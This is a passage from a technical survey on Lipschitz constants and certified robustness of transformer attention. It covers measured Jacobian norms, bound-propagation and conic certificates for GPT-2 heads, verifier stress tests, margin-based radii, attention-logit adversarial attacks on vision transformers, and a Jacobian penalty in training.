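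In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant could grow faster than √n in layers 0 and 6 on *Alice in Wonderland*. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed token radius. In GPT-2, the average magnitude of the token vectors after LayerNorm, and so the radius, changed with sequence length. Castin and colleagues trace this to GPT-2's learned positional encoding, the vectors that represent each token's position. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT learns its positional encoding too.

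### Measured norms and bounds in vision models

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* also compares the bounds with the measured Jacobian norms of single heads in ViT-L, using 5,000 images of 196 tokens each. The bound that uses the attention weights was closer to these norms than the two older bounds were.

The remaining slack probably comes mostly from the other factors in the bound. The bound's estimate of the softmax Jacobian norm stayed close to the exact value for the heads that Yudin and colleagues examined in the same model. But the bound multiplies that estimate by the norms of the token matrix and the query-key matrix, as if all of them stretched the same direction. In the layout with two tied leaders, this multiplication made the bound about 12 times the actual constant.

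Yudin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, which turned each of 100 test images into about 1,500 tokens. Their bound was again the lowest of the three. They left out the true norms because calculating them required too much computation, so this second experiment ranks the bounds but doesn't show how far each one is above the true norm.

Such measurements need not take too much compute. ViT-L has 24 layers of 16 heads, so 5,000 images require 1.92 million Jacobians. The Qwen model has as many layers and heads, so 100 images require 38,400. Even if the compute per head grows with the square of the sequence length, so that each Qwen head takes about 59 times as much, the total is about 1.2 times that of the ViT-L run, assuming the power method needs the same number of rounds.

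### Choices that change the number

Two careful measurements of the same layer can differ by a large factor because they measure different quantities. The examples in this table follow from the definitions.

| Choice | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the normalised tokens | Length √768, or length 1 with the factor moved into the weights | 27.7 times larger for length 1 |
| Input before or after normalisation | RMSNorm with gains of 1, all tokens with root mean square 50 | At most 1/50 as large before |
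| With or without the residual connection | Attention alone has local constant c | Between \|c − 1\| and c + 1 with it |
| Frobenius norm or largest single-token change | 100 outputs copy one token | 10 or 1 |
| All outputs or only the last token's | 100 outputs copy one token | 10 or 1 |

The first row compares two ways of writing the same computation. Castin and colleagues point out that one can absorb RMSNorm's gains into the attention weights, so that the attention layer receives tokens of length 1. The model's output stays the same, but the attention layer's constant changes. Measuring from the input of the normalisation layer removes this ambiguity, because the two versions compute the same function from there.

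The measured steepness can also depend on which layer and which part of the network is chosen. Castin and colleagues combined all the heads of a layer, whereas Yudin and colleagues measured each head separately. For a whole image classifier, Yudin and colleagues removed the layer that turns patches into tokens and applied the power method to everything after it. The value for one head can't be compared directly with the value for a layer's combined heads or for a whole classifier.

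How the values are summarised can affect the result more than all of these choices. In the two-key example at β = 100, the largest slope was 21 orders of magnitude above the median. A mean alone combines a few near-ties with many flat inputs, so the full distribution, or at least the median and the maximum, is much more informative.

### Recent language models

Few measurements of this kind have been made on language models from 2025 and 2026. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the Jacobians of the separate parts of a trained language model. Attention and the feedforward blocks amplified small changes, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted this. Normalisation may have this effect because dividing long token vectors by their root mean square also shrinks any change to them (second row of the table).

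Jaca and colleagues also applied a form of finite differences to whole generated answers. They added random vectors of a fixed length to the embeddings of a prompt, let the model generate an answer from each version, and compared the runs' internal vectors. The runs moved apart in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. Some jumps would occur with any layer, because the model picks a whole token at each step, and two runs that pick different tokens then have clearly different inputs.

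They propose that attention plays a key role in this behaviour. The measurements don't rule out other causes, since the feedforward blocks also amplified changes. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze parts of GPT-2 Large and traced the sharp borders between prompts to the feedforward blocks.

Jaca and colleagues also cite an analysis of the eigenvalues of the residual stream's Jacobian in full-size models. It found that early layers mostly rotate vectors, while late layers have nearly symmetric Jacobians and concentrate changes in fewer directions. A matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue equals its spectral norm if the matrix is symmetric, but can be smaller otherwise. The matrix in the worked example, for instance, has eigenvalues 3 and 5 but a spectral norm of 6.71. Eigenvalues alone can therefore understate how steep the early layers are.

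## Certified upper bounds for heads and whole networks

The power method gives lower bounds, so it cannot provide a certificate, which has to be an upper bound. The simplest certificate needs only a Lipschitz constant for each part of the network.

### Multiplying layers and adding branches

When one layer follows another, the first magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most its Lipschitz constant, and the second magnifies the result by at most its own, so the product of the constants bounds the two layers together. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their differences add up in the worst case, so the sum of the constants bounds the combined output. Luo and colleagues extend these rules to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products.

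A residual step x + f(x) whose branch f has Lipschitz constant c gets the bound 1 + c. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 such steps, one for attention and one for the feedforward layer in each block. If every branch has constant 1, the product of the bounds is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. This is also the number of paths through the network, because a change in the input can take either the branch or the shortcut at each step. Luo and colleagues describe multiplying the bounds of consecutive blocks as much tighter than adding up the bounds of all the paths. But if each block's bound is also a sum over paths, the two methods give the same number, because expanding the product gives the sum over all the paths.

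The bound is exact if every branch copies its input, since each step then doubles any change. Other branches with constant 1 give very different results:

| What each of the 24 branches does | Constant of the whole stack |
|---|---|
| Copies its input | 16,777,216 |
| Rotates its input by 90 degrees | 4,096 |
| Copies one fixed coordinate into a new one that no other branch reads | 5.1 |
| Reverses its input | 0 |

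In the third row, a change of 1 in the fixed coordinate becomes a change of 1 in each of 25 coordinates, so its length grows only to √25, or 5. A change of length 1 in the steepest direction grows to 5.1.

Two layers reach the product of their constants only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. Suppose the first layer stretches one of these directions by a factor of 100, the second stretches the other by the same factor, and each leaves vectors perpendicular to its own direction unchanged. The product bound is 10,000, but the two layers together stretch no vector by more than a factor of about 390.

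The layers also tend to be steep at different inputs. An attention layer comes close to its worst case only near a tie, and an input that produces a tie in one layer may not produce one in the next. The product bound multiplies the layers' worst cases, even if no single input to the network is bad for all of them.

### Normalisation bounds the tokens but is steep near zero

RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides a token x by s = √(‖x‖²/d + ε). Its Jacobian is

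(1/s) · (I − xxᵀ/(ds²)).

This multiplies a change perpendicular to x by 1/s and a change along x by ε/s³. The second factor is almost zero for ordinary tokens because making a token longer hardly changes its normalised version. The spectral norm is therefore 1/s, or about one over the token's root mean square. The norm is largest at the zero vector, where it equals 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. Learned gains multiply the norm by at most the largest absolute gain.

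LayerNorm behaves the same way, with the standard deviation in place of the root mean square. Brau and colleagues note that its slope grows without bound as the token's variance approaches zero. A token with equal entries has zero variance whatever its norm, so LayerNorm is steep along a line of vectors, whereas RMSNorm is steep only around zero.

Normalisation thus gives attention a finite token radius but adds a factor of up to 316. The worst cases for attention and normalisation can coincide, even though a token near zero is still short after normalisation. A variation on the earlier example with three tokens shows this. The width is 512, and attention reads only the first coordinate. Two long tokens point in opposite directions along the first axis, so normalisation turns them into (R, 0, …) and (−R, 0, …), with R² = 512. The third token is the zero vector, which attends uniformly. Its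 output changes with its normalised first coordinate at a rate of 342, and normalisation multiplies this by 316, so the total rate is about 108,000.

If the remaining token instead has a root mean square of 50 and points along the second axis, attention is still tied, but normalisation now divides by 50, so the rate falls to 6.8. A certificate that covers only inputs near a given one can use this. Moving a token by a distance δ lowers its root mean square by at most δ/√d, so a token with a large root mean square still has a large one after a small move.

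Without such a restriction, 24 residual steps with a factor of 316 in each branch give a bound of about 10⁶⁰. Newhouse and colleagues report a bound of 10²⁶⁴ for one trained transformer.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) avoids this "exponentially large product" by bounding the effect of small weight updates layer by layer and adding up the bounds. Each layer's bound still has the factor 1/√ε. It contains only that layer's own gains and value matrices, so the sum doesn't account for how later layers magnify a change.

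### Propagating linear bounds

Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is a widely used version, is a tighter method that bounds the network's output over a small region of inputs. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions that hold over the range its input can reach. It then works backwards from the output, substituting these bounds layer by layer. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a layer's upper bound where the coefficient is positive and its lower bound where the coefficient is negative. The result is a pair of linear functions of the input that bound the output and are easy to maximise or minimise over a ball or box.

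For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. The refinement α-CROWN searches for the best α, but the resulting bounds can still be loose. For example, the difference ReLU(z + 0.1) − ReLU(z) always lies between 0 and 0.1, but the best lower bound that linear bounds on the two ReLUs can give is −0.45, even with the best α. This is because the method bounds the two ReLUs separately, using a lower line for the first and an upper line for the second, although both depend on the same z.

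In attention, the logits are sums of products of query and key entries. Suppose a query entry q lies between q⁻ and q⁺, and a key entry k between k⁻ and k⁺. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give two planes that lie above the product:

qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺,

qk ≤ k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻.

The first plane comes from multiplying out (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) ≥ 0, and the second is derived similarly. If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the planes are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first plane gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane is exact and the second gives 3.

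The verifier that Liu and colleagues build on always uses the first plane. Taking the smaller of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but the minimum isn't linear, and keeping every combination of planes would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues instead write the minimum of a and b as a − ReLU(a − b) and apply the known linear bounds for ReLU. On 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, this gave more precise results for most tasks but took longer.

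Any plane that bounds the product qk from above is too high at the centre. If q and k each range from −1 to 1, the product is 1 at q = k = 1 and at q = k = −1, so the plane must be at least 1 at the midpoint q = k = 0, where the product is 0. In general, the error at the centre is at least the product of the two half-widths. A GPT-2 logit is a sum of 64 products of the form qk, divided by 8, so with half-widths of 0.1 an upper bound built from these planes is at least 0.08 too high at the centre.

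The softmax comes next. In the example from the beginning, "cat", "sat" and "down" have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first entries of their values are 1, 0 and 1. Let each logit move by up to 0.5. The weight of "cat" is then at most 0.844 and that of "down" at most 0.212. Adding these maxima gives an upper bound of 1.056 on the first output entry, which the output cannot reach because the weights sum to one. The true maximum is 0.893, reached when the logits of "cat" and "down" are as high as possible and that of "sat" is as low as possible.

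This works because raising the logit of key j changes the output at the rate pⱼ(vⱼ − output), where vⱼ is the value of key j along the chosen direction. Raising the logit therefore increases the output only if vⱼ is above the current output. After sorting the n keys by value, one has to check only n + 1 combinations of logits. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that no tighter bound is possible from the logit intervals alone. Adding this bound to a verifier similar to CROWN significantly raised the share of certified inputs for attention models trained on three image datasets.

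Bound propagation can also certify a Lipschitz constant on a small set. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the calculation of the Jacobian. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and switches, one for each ReLU, that are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the set, its switch is fixed. Otherwise the switch may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the method puts linear bounds on the product of the switch and the rest of the Jacobian.

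For the narrow bump built from three ReLUs, the certified slope is exactly zero on any interval outside the bump, because each ReLU stays either on or off throughout the interval. Multiplying the constants of the bump's two layers instead gives a bound of about 4,200 everywhere. Shi and colleagues measured inputs and outputs in the maximum norm and focused on ReLU networks. Their method scaled to practical convolutional networks, while exact methods at the time could handle only tens of neurons.

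### Why a single attention head is hard to certify

Verifiers based on bound propagation don't guarantee how loose their bounds are, so a weak certificate may mean either a fragile model or a poor method. Ataei addresses this for one attention head with fixed weights. Each token may move within a convex set, such as a ball or box around its original value. Projecting the head's output onto a chosen direction gives a single number, such as the head's contribution to one word's score minus its contribution to another's. The worst case is the largest value of this number over all allowed inputs, and the gap is the certificate minus the worst case.

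Ataei proved that finding the worst-case output is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, each confined to a box, and fixed values. One of the tokens supplies the query. The output always increases with the logit uᵀQu′, where u and u′ describe how the two tokens move and Q is a matrix, so maximising the output means maximising the logit. The logit is bilinear, so it reaches its maximum over the two boxes at a pair of corners, and a box with d coordinates has 2ᵈ corners. Choosing a corner means choosing a sign for each coordinate. Ataei constructed Q from a graph so that the best signs solve the maximum cut problem, which asks how to split the graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

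The difficulty comes from multiplying a query by a key when both can vary. The softmax adds no difficulty, because a larger logit always gives a larger output. When the logits can vary freely within intervals, sorting finds the exact worst case quickly.

Even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. Ataei shows that when the logit between the two tokens can vary over a range of 1.12 to 2, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's total range, unless P = NP. Both results are for tokens that vary within boxes. If two tokens move in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest logit is the spectral norm of Q times the two radii. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more keys or changing values.

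If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy, because each logit then depends on only one moving token. Let sⱼ be the logit of key j and hⱼ its value in the chosen direction. The output can reach a level λ exactly when some allowed input makes

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ)

zero or positive. Each term depends on its own token alone, so one can maximise the terms separately and add them up. The sum falls as λ rises, and the worst case is the λ at which it reaches zero. If 20 words have 10 possible synonyms each, there are 10²⁰ sentences, but each trial value of λ requires only 200 terms. When the word that supplies the query can change too, one repeats the calculation for each of its synonyms.

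### Two certificates for a moving query

For moving queries, Ataei gives a fast certificate and a more accurate one. The fast certificate first bounds every logit and attention weight. A greedy algorithm then shifts as much weight as these bounds allow towards the keys with the largest possible values. The gap is at most the width of the widest logit interval times half the range of the values. With a million keys, the greedy step takes 1.4 seconds once the logit bounds and the largest possible values are known.

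This certificate is nearly exact when attention stays peaked. If the logit of one of 100 keys exceeds all the others by at least 10 throughout the set, the gap is below 2% of half the range of the values. The certificate is less accurate when several keys have similar logits. Moving a token may raise its logit but lower its value, and the greedy certificate combines the highest logit with the highest value even if no position of the token gives both.

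The more accurate certificate accounts for this connection by solving a convex optimisation problem. Its variables are the token changes, the attention weights and a matrix that stands for all their products, so the logits and the output are linear in these variables. For an actual input, the matrix has rank one, which isn't a convex condition. Ataei therefore requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies several inequalities that hold for every actual input. This enlarges the set over which the solver maximises, so the result is at least as large as the true maximum.

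To include the softmax, Ataei writes each weight as exp(t), where t is the logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The region above the exponential curve is convex, and a standard constraint, the exponential cone, describes it exactly. The region below the curve isn't convex, so the relaxation bounds the weight from above by the chord between the two ends of the range of t. If this range has width w, the chord is too high by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight, which is 0.5% of that weight for w = 0.2 and 0.125% for w = 0.1.

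Ataei proved that the conic certificate's whole gap shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation radius, and that for some heads it shrinks no faster. The head's output typically moves in proportion to the radius, so the gap gets smaller relative to this movement as the radius shrinks. The greedy certificate's gap can shrink at the same rate as the movement, which leaves its relative error unchanged.

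### Results on GPT-2

Ataei tested these certificates on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each normalised token vector could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The table gives median gaps for queries at the fifth token, as a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest output in the set. A gap of 0.02 means the certificate is too high by 2% of this difference. Interval bounds are a cruder form of bound propagation that tracks only the range of each number.

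| Query | Radius | Interval bounds | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 2% | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
| Moving | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| Moving | 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Moving | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

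The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases that Ataei compared. With a fixed query, Ataei measured each bound's gap from the exact worst case, and the gaps for CROWN and α-CROWN were typically about four times as large as the conic certificate's. With a moving query, they were typically about 7 to 22 times as large, but these gaps were measured from the worst input that a search found, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller.

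The conic certificate is more accurate but much slower. It took a median of 10 seconds per case with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a moving one, while CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN less than a second. Among the fast methods, CROWN is better than the greedy certificate at the smallest radii, but at a radius of 1% with a moving query it is about eight times as loose.

In the experiments, GPT-2's attention weights are so sensitive that a radius of only about 0.4% of each token's length is typically enough for the certified range of some attention weight to span a factor of e, or 2.7. One key provably stayed ahead of all the others throughout the set in only two of 6,480 cases, so the nearly exact result for peaked attention rarely applies to these heads. Splitting the logit intervals and certifying the pieces separately, with 24 solver runs per head, reduced the median relative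 gap on one prompt from 0.087 to 0.020 at a radius of 1%.

Ataei attributes much of the looseness of bound propagation to bounding one operation at a time. LayerNorm's variance is an extreme example. If a vector of width d starts with all entries equal and moves by at most ρ, its variance can reach at most ρ²/d. Bounding each squared entry separately lets every entry reach its maximum at once and gives (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is 767 times too large for GPT-2 small (d = 768). Searching for better slopes can't fix this. Up to 500 rounds of optimisation in α-CROWN changed the median ratio of its bound to the conic certificate by less than 0.1%.

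The losses are larger when the calculation includes a whole block. Ataei subtracted the linear part of a GPT-2 block's response and bounded the effect of the remainder on a head in the next block. The sum of the operations' separate maxima had a median of 140 times the true second-order maximum. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's actual bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times larger again.

The conic certificate covers only one head. Its inputs are tokens after LayerNorm, so it leaves out the steepness of normalisation, and it doesn't track changes through the feedforward block or later layers. Multiplying certificates for separate layers would bring back the looseness of the product rule. Ataei names certification across multiple layers as the next problem.

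Long contexts are difficult too, because the matrix of products grows with the number of tokens. With a moving query and 13 keys, a typical run took 382 seconds. Ataei describes a version that uses many smaller matrices, whose total size grows only linearly with the number of keys, but has not measured how much accuracy this version loses. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

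### Testing verifiers on known answers

When verifiers disagree, there is often no independent answer to compare them with. The annual competition VNN-COMP uses a majority vote to settle disagreements that stem from numerical tolerance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead built 225 test cases in which provably no allowed change alters the predicted class. They ran five verifiers on these cases with a limit of 600 seconds each.

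One group of 46 cases uses pairs of ReLUs whose difference can never be negative, like the pair with the 0.1 offset. No verifier solved more than 36 of them. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved all 17 cases with softmax attention, while Marabou and nnenum didn't support the calculation.

The perfect scores on attention are weak evidence of how verifiers would do on harder cases. Troxell and colleagues prove these 17 cases robust by showing that the order of the logits can't change and that a Lipschitz bound on the attention layer keeps the output from crossing a class border. A fairly crude bound is therefore enough for all of them, and none tests a verifier near a tie.

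Troxell and colleagues also found wrong results when they tested verifiers on some ReLU networks for which they had calculated the exact distance to the nearest input with a different class. When they set the radius to 99.9% of this distance, several verifiers wrongly reported that the network was not robust, mainly because of numerical tolerances. When they set it slightly above the exact distance, a popular verifier wrongly reported that the network was robust because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug.

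### When a certificate is false

Proofs about Lipschitz bounds use exact real numbers, but the programs that compute certificates use rounded ones. Rounding can put a computed bound slightly below the true Lipschitz constant, which makes the certificate invalid, whereas an error in the other direction only makes the bound looser.

Brau and colleagues point out that stopping the power method early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and therefore overestimates the guaranteed radius. Small errors compound across layers. If the estimate for each of 24 layers is 1% too low, the product of the estimates is 21% too low, and the claimed radius is 27% too large.

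Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the matrix WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W, and squares it repeatedly so that the largest eigenvalue dominates. The Frobenius norm of each resulting matrix is at least as large as its largest eigenvalue, so taking the appropriate root gives an upper bound at every stage. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the bound is 6.729 before any squaring and 6.7083 after one, while the true value is 6.7082. The method must store the whole matrix, which is practical for weights but not for the Jacobian of an attention layer on a long sequence.

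Optimisation solvers can also return values that are too low. In an early run on artificial heads, Ataei found that an allowed input reached a value above the solver's in 230 of 60,154 cases, by up to 0.00066. Ataei now calculates the bound from the dual problem, which combines the constraints using multipliers. Any valid multipliers give a true upper bound, even if they aren't optimal. The calculation also allows for rounding and for constraints that the solver satisfied only approximately. On GPT-2, this typically raised the bound by only 0.0000002.

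Other failures come from the software itself. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains networks to have large certified radii. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as robust within a distance of 1.58, but an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

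## What the constants say about robustness

A certificate bounds how far a network's output can move. Whether that movement changes a classifier's prediction also depends on how far the top class's score is above the second-highest score.

### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let F(x) be the vector of scores for an input x, y the predicted class and j any other class. The lead of y over j is F_y(x) − F_j(x). This is the dot product of F(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position y, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √2. If F has Lipschitz constant L and the input moves by δ, then F moves by at most L‖δ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

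‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the highest class score minus the second highest. (The logit margin of an attention query is a different quantity.)

The example near the beginning, with a margin of 3 and L = 10, had a radius of 3/(10√2), or about 0.21. The factor √2 is needed because one score can rise while the other falls by the same amount. In the maximum norm, the factor is 2.

The radius can also be computed directly from the Lipschitz constants of the score differences. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) treats the prediction as a separate two-class problem against each rival class and takes the smallest of the resulting radii. This can give a larger radius than using the bound √2 · L, because two scores rarely move in exactly opposite directions as fast as L allows.

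The guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction, so a confident but wrong prediction can also have a large radius. Benchmarks therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size.

### Why a large constant does not prove fragility

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same predictions. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii don't change. A small constant is therefore useful only if the margins stay large.

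A large constant doesn't show that a prediction is fragile either. If the two attention weights in the two-key example serve as class scores, the border between the classes is where the weights are equal. When the keys differ by a vector of length 1, a query with a gap of 0.5 has to move at least 0.5 to reach that border, whatever the inverse temperature β is.

| β | Margin | Global constant | Certified radius | Local constant | Distance to the border |
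|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 35 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5 |

Raising β from 1 to 100 doesn't move the classifier's border, but it increases the global constant a hundredfold, which suggests a much more fragile classifier, and reduces the local constant by nineteen orders of magnitude, which suggests a much more robust one. The certified radius, which uses the global constant, is correct in every row but becomes much smaller than necessary. Using the local constant in the formula instead would give a false radius of about 3 × 10¹⁹ at β = 100.

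Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as independent properties. Heavy data augmentation may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove that it is. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its margins may be tiny.

They also compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. An ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on this image, but lost all of it within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 had a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller, but this was enough to guarantee that its prediction would not change within a distance of about 0.24, more than three times as far.

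The 0.07 is an upper bound on the true distance for ResNet-56, because an actual change of that length reaches the border, while the 0.24 is a guaranteed lower bound for the other network. Since ResNet-56 loses its margin of 10.2 within 0.07, its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 100. Both distances are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.24 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers alters each one by about 1/255, which is one step in an 8-bit image.

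### Two networks with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues compared two multilayer perceptrons (networks without attention) that each classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The researchers attacked both networks by making changes of increasing Euclidean length to 2,000 test images.

The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under larger attacks. On unaltered images it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but this probability fell slowly as the attacks grew, while the other network's fell sharply.

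These bounds use the root mean square of a vector instead of its Euclidean length. For 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common benchmark, would require a margin of 0.17 in the first network and 87 in the second.

The experiment supports a link between smaller Lipschitz bounds and robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because the two networks also differed in their optimiser and in how training limited their weights. Each bound is the product of the layers' norms, so the true constants may differ by much less than the bounds, which differ by a factor of 500.

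### How saturated attention hides a steep border

Without a certificate, researchers estimate robustness by attacking a network and counting the predictions that stay correct. Most attacks use gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, while keeping the total change within an allowed budget. The accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might make more predictions wrong.

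Peaked attention can make such attacks fail because the softmax output then barely changes with the scores, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes as a vanishing-gradient problem. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop it. But the gradient through the values, with the attention weights held fixed, is still sizeable and determines most of the signs. The attack therefore changes the value vectors but hardly affects the attention weights.

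*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured this imbalance in image transformers. In most of the layers examined, the part of the gradient passing through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the part passing through the values. These are medians over tokens and heads for a single random image.

They then designed attacks that raise the attention logits directly, because logits don't saturate and their gradients remain useful even where the softmax is flat. The attacker could choose every pixel in one 16 by 16 square at the corner of an image, which corresponds to a single token. One version of the attack made the class token, which gathers the evidence for the final prediction, attend more to this square. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images for three pretrained models. ViT-B-384 takes larger images, so the square covers only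 0.17% of each.

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| Random search without gradients | 49.8% | 65.9% | 57.3% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| PGD with momentum | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| PGD with momentum, also raising the class token's logits | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% |

Under the standard attack alone, ViT-B-384 appears to have 31.2% robust accuracy, but the true figure is at most 1.9%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of transformers for this reason. The extra term helped less on DeiT-B, so saturation explains more of the apparent robustness in some models than in others.

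Momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, greatly improved the attack by itself. The result also depends on where the attack measures attention. A rival attack that raised the attention weights after the softmax left ViT-B at 17.5%, even with momentum, because its gradient still passes through the flat softmax.

Another common check is to compare PGD with a gradient-free attack. If random search breaks more predictions than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. If it breaks fewer, that doesn't rule out a problem. On ViT-B, random search was much weaker than PGD, yet most of the images that survived PGD were still vulnerable. An evaluation of a transformer should therefore include an attack on the attention logits as well as several general attacks.

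The weakness resembles the earlier construction with one outlier and many followers. In a simplified model, Lovisotto and colleagues found that a smaller change could redirect attention to one token when the query and key matrices were larger, when vectors had more entries, and when queries and keys formed separate clusters. With separate clusters, moving one key towards the queries can make it the best match for nearly all of them. Training makes the query and key matrices larger. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of their product was 61 after training, compared with 0.8 for random weights.

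The same method worked on DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs. In one version, the standard attack used a square covering less than 0.64% of the image and lowered average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 54.4 to 31.8. Adding a term that pulled attention towards a single token in the first transformer layer lowered the score to 2.1.

### A penalty on the softmax Jacobian

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* trains transformers to have small softmax Jacobians, with the aim of making them more robust. Its penalty, JaSMin, uses the paper's bound g₁ = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are again a query's two largest attention weights. The method takes the largest g₁ among the queries in each head and sums the logarithms of these values over all heads and layers. It then multiplies the sum by a coefficient and adds the result to the training loss.

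The penalty pushes attention towards one of two extremes. If g₁ is at most 0.09, then p₁(1 − p₁) is also at most 0.09, so p₁ is either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The penalty favours the one-hot extreme, where g₁ approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, whereas uniform weights on n keys can't bring g₁ below 1/n.

A second version penalises g₁/g_k, where g_k is the same expression for the k-th and (k+1)-th largest weights. This ratio is smallest when at least k keys share the attention equally, so the penalty favours spread-out attention. A small constant in the denominator also keeps the penalty low for attention that is almost exactly one-hot. This version doesn't work directly with the mask of a text-generating model, because the first tokens can attend to fewer than k keys.

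Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B model on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They compared JaSMin with Specformer, which penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 or 4/255. PGD took four steps, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, took ten. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

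| Dataset and method | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Specformer on all three matrices | 90.1 | 28.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, first version | 88.8 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.0 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
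| Imagenette, Specformer | 98.1 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, k = 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, k = 70 | 96.4 | 46.0 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

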